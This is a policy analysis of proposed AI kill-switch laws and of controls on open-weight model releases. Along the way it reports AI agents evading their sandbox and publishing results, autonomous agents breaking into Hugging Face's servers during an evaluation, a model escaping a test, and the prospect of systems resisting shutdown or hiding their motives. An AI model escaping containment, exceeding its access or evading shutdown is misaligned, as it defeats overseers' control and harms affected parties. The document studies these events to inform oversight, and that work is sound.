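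President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the most advanced AI models, on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive that took Fable 5 offline. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the order directs agencies to set a classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and to offer developers of such models a voluntary framework under which the government could examine a model for 30 days before its wider release. Officials had cut that period from 90 days to satisfy the industry. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Perez adds that it does not specify who may halt a deployment and gave the June directive no legal basis. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which helps only after a break-in.

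### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules through its cybersecurity agency. Companies subject to the rules would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

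When writing the rules, the department must also consider milder measures, including throttling a model's speed or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Deletion is not on the list, and a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights and operating records. The company could therefore later reverse a shutdown, much as it could bring back a retired model.

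Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such incidents include cases where a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct nobody intended. They also include a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

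After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security may determine that an incident has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary of Homeland Security does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

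The department could design its rules around measures that apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, but it could issue its own orders only after an incident. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had to decide when each piece of work could resume. Under the bill, a government official would have to make the same decision without criteria.

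### Whether it would cover internal research models

The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate a "covered technology", defined as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It must make "such technology" available to a third party through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

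Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude a model used only by the developer's staff. The bill's text is less clear, because the third-party condition is in the definition of a covered company, and the definition of covered technology does not mention customers.

The answer depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, an internal research model falls outside the bill because nobody else can use it. If it means technology of that kind, the bill covers OpenAI because OpenAI sells other large models. OpenAI would then have to be able to stop any "covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model it never released.

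Reading the words model by model seems more natural, but it would exempt every new model until the year after its launch, because a model has no revenue in the year before it launches. Under this reading, the bill could not cover Fable 5, released in June 2026, until January 2027, and Anthropic had already released a newer model by November 2026. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended this exemption, which supports the broader reading. A company facing a penalty would still argue for the narrower one, and a court might agree.

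Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and every year afterwards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count. But the department could update only those two definitions, so it apparently could not remove another important limit, the exclusion of anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

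### The bill applied to four events

The table assumes that the bill had been law in 2026 with its definitions unchanged.

| Event | Does the bill cover the company and model? | Was there a covered incident? | Could Homeland Security have ordered a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running research model | Only on the broader reading, and only if development cost enough | Arguably, during ordinary internal use | Possibly |
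| Hugging Face intrusion | Only on the broader reading | Disputed, because it began in a test | Uncertain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only on the broader reading | Almost certainly not | No |
| Kimi K3 | Doubtful | Probably not, because K3 escaped during a test | Probably not, and private copies would keep running |

The exclusion for testing would probably not protect OpenAI over its long-running model, which was doing research for staff when it evaded its sandbox and posted its results publicly. The government could call this a loss of control, since the model got around its restrictions without permission. OpenAI could reply that the model used a forbidden route to pursue the goal it had been given, and that the bill requires the goal itself to be unintended. The main obstacle to an order would be that no third party could use the model.

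The Hugging Face intrusion raises both problems. OpenAI never offered Internal Model 1 to customers, and although GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, it had no revenue from 2025. The attack also began during a cybersecurity evaluation. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when agents ran commands on another company's servers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still trying to pass its test. The government's argument better fits the exclusion's likely purpose, which is to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely, but OpenAI's fits the wording at least as well.

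The exclusion could have mattered even more before the attack. If the unauthorised agent activity that OpenAI's staff saw in late May had counted as a covered incident, the company would have had to report it to the government by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI would not have had to report the activity if it could have described it as part of structured testing.

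PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that Lieu and Moran cited the June directive against Anthropic and the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the bill. But the bill would not have authorised that directive. Amazon's researchers had talked Fable 5 into finding software flaws, so the model was doing what its users asked, and their work was probably structured testing anyway. The bill would not have prevented the directive either. It does not stop other departments from using other laws, so the Commerce Department could still have imposed its export controls.

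Kimi K3 had no revenue in 2025 either, so even the broader reading would cover Moonshot only if K3 cost enough to develop and Moonshot's earlier large models had earned $500 million that year. Homeland Security could investigate abroad where the law allowed, but it would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China. It might more easily penalize American cloud companies that host K3, because the bill covers anyone with high enough revenue who operates a large model and sells access to it. A laboratory that runs K3 only for its own research would fall outside the bill on either reading unless it also sold access to other large models.

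### Who holds the switch in other laws

According to Anews, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and that the developer would be responsible for using it. Leaving the decision to the developer avoids the risk of a mistaken government order, but it would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's responders could have stopped an evaluation and decided there was no need. Kennedy's description refers to selling a model, so it does not clearly cover internal use, and it does not specify what a developer would have to do about published weights.

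Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, meaning a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An order could apply only to particular people or purposes, so the Secretary could stop a company from using a model for AI research while customers continued to use it for other work.

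To issue an order, the Secretary must find an imminent risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's long-running model did nothing on that scale. Autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, but the government would have had to show that they threatened far greater harm than they caused. A research agent that only sped up AI development would not meet this threshold.

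If the Secretary reached a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent, a provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once they were met. A developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

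The FRONTIER Act would also give the government evidence from outside the company, whereas under H.R. 9917 it would depend mainly on the company's own report. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire licensed independent assessors, who could see unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

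Unusually, an order under the Act would also apply to modified versions of the model, including retrained and compressed ones, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. The order could therefore cover a successor trained on examples that a withdrawn research agent had written, but not faster training code written by that agent. It would not automatically cover a successor that the company had finished before the order, though the Secretary could name that model separately.

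An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights would probably not be bound. The rule on modified versions therefore works best within a company and its business network, and offers little control over independent copies.

The Act would also make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, Anthropic could have asked a court to declare the June directive unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. The government could have replied that it had ordinary export-control reasons, and the court would then have had to determine the real reasons for a directive the government never published.

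In the European Union, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An internal research agent might fit either exclusion, although a regulator could argue that an agent writing most of a company's code is essential to its products. If the weights are already public, the Commission can order the provider to stop distributing them but cannot recover copies that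 others have downloaded.

The Act requires only high-risk systems to have a stop button, which must halt them "in a safe state". The listed high-risk uses include hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but not AI research. Perez notes that even where the requirement applies, the law rarely specifies who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state.

California's legislature passed a broader requirement in 2024, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the final text this included stopping training, so the rule would have covered models that had no customers yet. Developers of open models had objected that an earlier version seemed to make them responsible for copies they no longer controlled, and the final text limited the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's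 control. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people used them.

| Law or bill | Who can order a stop | Internal use | Copies outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | Unclear | Possibly those on large commercial hosts |
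| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | The company | Apparently outside | Not addressed in Kennedy's description |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce | Expressly included | Only those held by the developer's affiliates, successors or associates |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Mostly outside | Provider can stop distribution only |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Included, with training | Expressly outside |

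### Evidence on why people fail to stop AI systems

Perez examined some 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories coded each case independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the coding recorded what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, this was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act. For physical harms and systems that act as agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system.

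The result for agents supports a duty to maintain a switch, as H.R. 9917 proposes. But incident collections tend to include cases of reported harm. If an operator stops a system before it does damage, the case may never enter the data, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails in general. A report may also omit a stop that took place. Using two models from different laboratories reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but both could misread the same vague news story. They also had to judge whether a stop would have been possible, which is difficult even for a human investigator with full access to the records.

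Few of these incidents are likely to have involved automated AI research systems, and OpenAI's failure in June was of a different kind. The company had the authority to stop its evaluation and, as it showed in July, most of the technical means, but it did not accurately understand what the agents were doing. A law requiring only a switch would not have corrected that, but outside assessors or a duty to report early warnings might have.

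Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again. Of the two House bills, H.R. 9917 would require a company to keep the weights and records but does not cover restarting the system. The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for ending an order, but its emergency provisions do not require the developer to preserve anything.

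Stopping an agent that depends on several companies also requires the developer, the cloud provider and the customer who runs the scaffold to coordinate. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop the agent at each of these points, emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators, and safeguards for when a stop fails. These measures would give the government another way to act if a developer's own switch did not work, but each additional switch could also be used by mistake.

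### Objections to a mandatory switch

Kennedy tried to move his bill quickly through the Senate on 16 September, but doing so required the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, refused. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, the outcome does not show how a vote would have gone. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay.

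The thresholds in H.R. 9917 resolve most of Paul's objection, since a clinic's software would not earn $500 million a year. But the bill also covers companies that operate a system incorporating a large model. A big medical software company that built its product on Claude might therefore need its own kill switch, although Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as imposing a duty on developers of the most powerful systems.

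Congress has imposed this kind of duty before. Perez cites an 1893 law that required interstate railways to fit trains with continuous brakes so that the driver could control the speed. But engineers then already knew how to build effective brakes, and a train could not work around them. Semafor points out that an AI model might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch.

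Possible resistance to shutdown is a reason to require better switches, and H.R. 9917 makes interference with a shutdown grounds for an order. But that order would go to the company whose switch had just failed. The bill does not expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it requires an audit only after a company confirms it has carried out an order. Homeland Security could require rehearsals in its rules. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find and stop the last known version of its research models. A drill might have revealed beforehand that its list was incomplete.

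Businesses have a different worry. A shutdown order could suddenly disable services they depend on, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a continuity concern. H.R. 9917 would require the department to consider this when it writes the rules, including the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to an earlier model. A company that received an order would also have to notify users where practicable, but the bill does not guarantee them any warning.

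Officials could also misuse the power or act on weak evidence. Slaughter and May's article, an interview with lawyers at the firm Cravath, raises the question of whether a small number of officials now make such decisions according to their own views. The June suspension makes that a reasonable concern. Under H.R. 9917, a company that asked for reconsideration would get an answer within seven days of the order, but from the same Secretary who issued it. The FRONTIER Act would give companies more protection, because the Secretary would have to share the evidence and prove the case at a hearing. But that hearing could take weeks, and the company would have to obey the provisional order in the meantime.

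Trump objects to regulation itself. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes his claim that strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That seems exaggerated for a duty to maintain a switch, since Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 in a few hours without any such law. It is more plausible for shutdown orders, which could cost a company a large part of its revenue. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports H.R. 9917, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. But if the main providers of hosted models already have that ability, the bill would change more by requiring incident reports and authorising government orders than by requiring the switch.

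### Prospects at the end of 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists twelve cosponsors, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when he will chair the House Democratic caucus and his party will control the House.

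Democrats will also control the Senate, by 56 seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their majorities are large enough to pass a bill with some Republican support but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among several leading proposals and reported no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

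Senators had also been drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, with a right to challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill and had not published a text. A power that covered only releases would not apply to research agents that a company never releases.

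Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These audits could show the Commerce Secretary how a company uses its research agents before anything goes wrong, but Trahan had published only an outline of her version by late November.

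## Proposals to control open weights before release

None of the bills before Congress could recall a model whose weights are already public. A government that wants to limit an open-weight research agent has to act before the developer publishes it, or settle for making existing copies harder to obtain and run.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a list of points on which a group of AI experts agreed. They thought the debate was no longer a contest between rigid camps for and against openness. They expected open and closed models to coexist, but thought some future models might be dangerous enough to need a more restricted release. People still disagree about who should identify those models, and on what evidence.

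### Release in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has made one of the fuller proposals. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a developer should open a model only as far as it can show is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it, or let people experiment with it in a sandbox without giving them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

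| Form of release | Who gets the weights | Can the developer still withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | No |
| Restricted download | Approved researchers | Only if all of them comply and nobody leaks a copy |
| Sandbox | Nobody outside the developer | Yes |
| No release | Nobody outside the developer | Yes, by ending internal use |

The restricted download is modeled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them access to health data. But a single leak of weights does more damage, because it turns a restricted release into an open one. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. The sandbox is much safer, though it may be too limiting for researchers who want to study the model's internal calculations.

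Özcan and colleagues suggest using a safety case as evidence, citing the UK AI Security Institute's approach as an example. OpenAI later proposed the same kind of structured argument for training runs. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to set the danger thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would apply these standards to their own models. The proposal contains no numerical thresholds and does not name anyone to make the final decision when a developer and an institute disagree. In its later *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations adds that thresholds should depend on a model's capabilities, field of use and deployment setting.

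Without shared thresholds, each developer decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a hosted model with extra protections because the model might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated version of its R1 model. Özcan and colleagues report that R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with making weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the public had no comparable assessment of R1 to check this.

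### A research model in the tiers

Suppose a European company has trained a model to do AI research and wants to publish the weights. Its evaluators would first need to set a danger threshold for research ability, because Özcan and colleagues mostly discuss weapons and cyberattacks. They might give the model thirty unpublished research questions, a good scaffold and a fixed amount of computing power, then ask experts how many of its results they would accept.

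The evaluators should test the model as its least careful user would run it. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "abliterated" models, whose safety training users have removed. The evaluators would therefore retrain some copies to remove their refusals and others to improve their research skills, and apply the threshold to the most capable version.

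If the model passed, the company could offer it as a hosted service for 90 days before publishing anything. Özcan and colleagues do not propose such a period, but it would suit their approach, because the company could watch thousands of people use the model while still being able to withdraw it. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running research model this way, after its usual tests had missed them.

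If an agent broke out of its sandbox in the fifth week to post its results on a public website, the company could stop every copy within hours, look for the cause, retrain the model and start the 90 days again. If the company had published the weights on the first day, it could only warn users and offer them a repaired version.

After the hosted period, outside researchers could try to retrain the model in a sandbox. If retraining that cost a few thousand dollars pushed it over the threshold, the company would keep it hosted. Otherwise, the company could publish it, or start with restricted downloads if the results were unclear.

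A hosted period protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and Moonshot had already committed to publishing Kimi K3 when its eleven hosted days began. Hosting also takes a lot of computing power, so a university that trained a similar model might be unable to host it for three months.

The company would face a harder problem in writing the safety case. A developer can argue that a general model is safe because it is bad at designing weapons, an ability few customers want, but it can't make the same argument about a research model's ability to do research. It would have to show that the world could cope with many more people running such agents, which depends on other laboratories, hardware, and scaffolds that nobody has written yet. A safety institute might be able to judge whether a model is likely to escape from its sandbox, but it has no established method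 for judging whether the world could cope.

### What a release adds to what is already available

Withholding a model achieves little if people can get an equivalent elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, given everything else people can use. If a criminal group has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools and a 12% chance with the new model, the release adds two percentage points of risk.

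By Moonshot's own scores, K3's lead over earlier open models varies widely between benchmarks. The strongest of those models in its comparison was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 beat it by 2.3 points on PostTrainBench and 7.9 on MLS-Bench-Lite, the two research benchmarks, but by 29 points on SWE-Marathon. An evaluator who looked only at PostTrainBench might have concluded that publishing K3 would change almost nothing, but the SWE-Marathon result suggests that it gave open-weight users a much better agent for long engineering work.

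The comparison also depends on which alternatives count as available. Releasing a model that nobody can withdraw adds risk even when an equally capable model is already available from a company that can cut off access. K3 arguably added no research ability to what people could already buy, since Claude Fable 5 did better on both research benchmarks, but Anthropic can cut off Fable 5's customers and did cut off all of them in June. AIPGWG's *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, makes the related recommendation that marginal risk be judged across the whole range between fully open and fully closed release. An evaluator should compare publication with a hosted service and a sandbox as well as with no release.

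Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the criminal group's chances by two percentage points, and each compares its model only with the previous one. Each release looks minor, but together they raise the group's chances from 10% to 30%. Evaluators could also compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date to measure the total increase. A government could then see when it needs better defences, but the total would not justify blocking an eleventh model that was no better than the tenth.

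Withholding weights also gains only limited time. Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column, cites Georgia Tech research finding that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance when released and can close the remaining gap in about 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. That is almost exactly the length of the 90-day hosted period, so another developer might have published an equally good model by the time the European company finished its tests.

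### The case for openness

Opponents of restrictions argue that open weights also reduce some risks. With a copy of the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. The studies of data filtering and unlearning described earlier depended on this access. A hosted model, by contrast, can change without its users knowing. In June, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some AI researchers without telling them, which it could not have done to people running their own copies. Weights alone do not permit complete scrutiny, though, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private.

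Open weights also increase competition. Any company with enough servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Townhall puts the average price per million tokens at $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a report by two committees of the House of Representatives on American companies' use of Chinese open models. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it only "limited flexibility".

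Independence from any one supplier or government became a stronger argument for open weights after June, when an American order cut off customers around the world from Fable 5 for 19 days. People running an open model on their own machines would not have been affected. They also keep their own records. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* recounts that a US judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could hand them over because they were stored on its servers.

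The argument that open weights help defenders draws on the July attack on Hugging Face, whose security team had more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions to analyse. According to Townhall, a closed model refused to do the work because of its safety restrictions, so the team used an open model on its own systems. The team reconstructed the intrusion within hours without sending sensitive evidence to another company. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights private had not protected Hugging Face. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders might have done the same analysis, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

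More than 20 companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and IBM, made several of these arguments in a joint letter published on 24 July, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights. The White House was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models at the time. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that a ban would leave "a small number of single points of failure". CEPA, a policy research centre, reports that OpenAI signed a few days later.

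The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers who find a flaw in open-source software can repair it, and most users want the repair. The Centre for Future Generations points out that users can also remove a model's safeguards, and some of them want to.

Critics of restrictions suspect that closed laboratories mainly want protection from cheaper rivals. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* attributes part of the recent concern to leaders of closed laboratories who call their open competitors inherently risky. These companies have a commercial interest in restrictions, since an open model that costs an eighth as much takes customers from them. But the letter's signatories have interests too. GZERO Media notes that open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services and NVIDIA's chips. The motives on both sides are a reason to want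 independent tests, but they don't show what those tests would find.

Dario Amodei rejected the charge against his own company. In a statement Anthropic published, he wrote that he does not regard bans on Chinese open models as "a useful measure", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. This position would still allow restrictions on dangerous models, so it is closer to the tiered proposal than to the industry letter.

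### Government testing and licensing

Government testing before release could give a tiered system evidence that the developer did not produce. But the voluntary US framework that followed in August from the June executive order reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Early testing matters most for these models, because nobody can correct every copy after publication.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Europe's AI Act covers open models. Özcan and colleagues report that the code encourages developers of these models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

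Voluntary testing could stop a cooperative developer from publishing a dangerous model by mistake, but it would not cover developers who decline to take part. Once a foreign model is available as a hosted service, a government can test it without the developer's help, but it cannot delay the release of the model's weights. K3's hosted release gave other countries eleven days to prepare.

The Manhattan Institute proposes to encourage American companies to have their models tested by offering an exemption from antitrust law. Leading laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. More American models would then be evaluated, and some users might switch to them from Chinese models.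 However, more weights would also be released that could not be recalled, and the schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model on time.

A compulsory licence would go further, because publishing weights without one would be illegal. It could stop any developer with staff and assets in the country from releasing them. In the United States, it would raise a question under the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes.

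American courts faced a similar question over encryption software. Export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the code of an encryption program. In 1999, a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court ruled that the code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed.

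These cases concerned code that people had written and could read. Nobody can read a model's 2.8 trillion weights, and most people who download them want to run the model, so the reasoning in *Corley* seems to fit weights better. A researcher could answer that weights are also scientific results, which other scientists study and discuss. Courts have not settled the matter. A licence with clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that let officials refuse for any reason. A duty to test a model and publish the results would probably be easier still to defend, because developers would not need permission to release it.

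Moonshot could not rely on the First Amendment to publish in China, but Americans have some right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from other countries only to people who asked for it. An American who wanted to download K3 could cite that case against a ban.

### What export controls can still reach

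In January 2025, the US government issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption gave other countries a reason to turn to open models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead treated access to a hosted model as an export.

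Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The best candidates are probably what a developer has not released, such as its training code, unpublished checkpoints, and technical help for foreign users. Chips are another candidate, since anyone with the weights still needs hardware.

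Data may be another chokepoint. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for a dangerous purpose is often harder to obtain than the model. Restricting data would work less well for AI research, because its literature is mostly public. But laboratories do not publish their detailed records of what their research agents tried and how well each attempt worked. Those records could help someone train a better agent, and a government could control their export.

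According to GZERO Media, the White House was considering a more direct measure in July, which was to place Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to do certain business with the foreign organisations on this list. Listing Moonshot could disrupt its commercial agreements with American hosts and would discourage cautious companies from using its models. It would not remove K3 from machines that already had it or affect users outside the United States.

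American controls can also encourage foreign releases. Lawfare reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the directive against Fable 5, and advertised it as a model companies could run anywhere without worrying about borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Work on some of these releases must have begun long before the directive, but the directive gave their makers a selling point.

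### Duties on platforms and cloud providers

A law could also require websites such as Hugging Face to check that a large model has a safety case before hosting it, and to remove the model if a regulator finds the case inadequate. This would stop most casual users from getting models that fail the requirement and make it harder for an unknown developer to reach a large audience. It would work best in the first hours after a mistaken release, when few people have a copy.

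After that, removal becomes much less effective. A platform can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but a compressed or retrained version is a different file. Both kinds of K3 derivative soon appeared. The Centre for Future Generations notes that weights also spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator who could be ordered to remove them.

Cloud companies could refuse to offer a restricted model as a service. A regulator could check this easily, because these services advertise the models they sell. It would be much harder to stop a customer who rents a server and loads K3 onto it privately. The cloud company would have to either inspect what its customers run, which many customers would reject for good reasons, or guess from patterns of use. A rule for cloud companies would not cover an organisation that runs the model on its own hardware.

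Duties on American platforms would also burden many harmless users. DoorDash told the House committees that it already treats an open model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks that nobody has altered the model files. A rule requiring such precautions for risky uses would keep the models available, but it would not restrain anyone who wanted to use one for unsupervised AI research.

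### China's position

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so a decision in Beijing could restrict more of them than any American rule. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage openness and sharing in AI. In the same speech, he called for security and control, and for better measures against losing control of AI. Many observers took his remarks on openness as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers that reading too simple. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

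Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but it evidently did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models win Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and let other people supply the computing power the companies lack. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change Beijing's position, because the state already monitors the platforms on which they would have to organise. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it.

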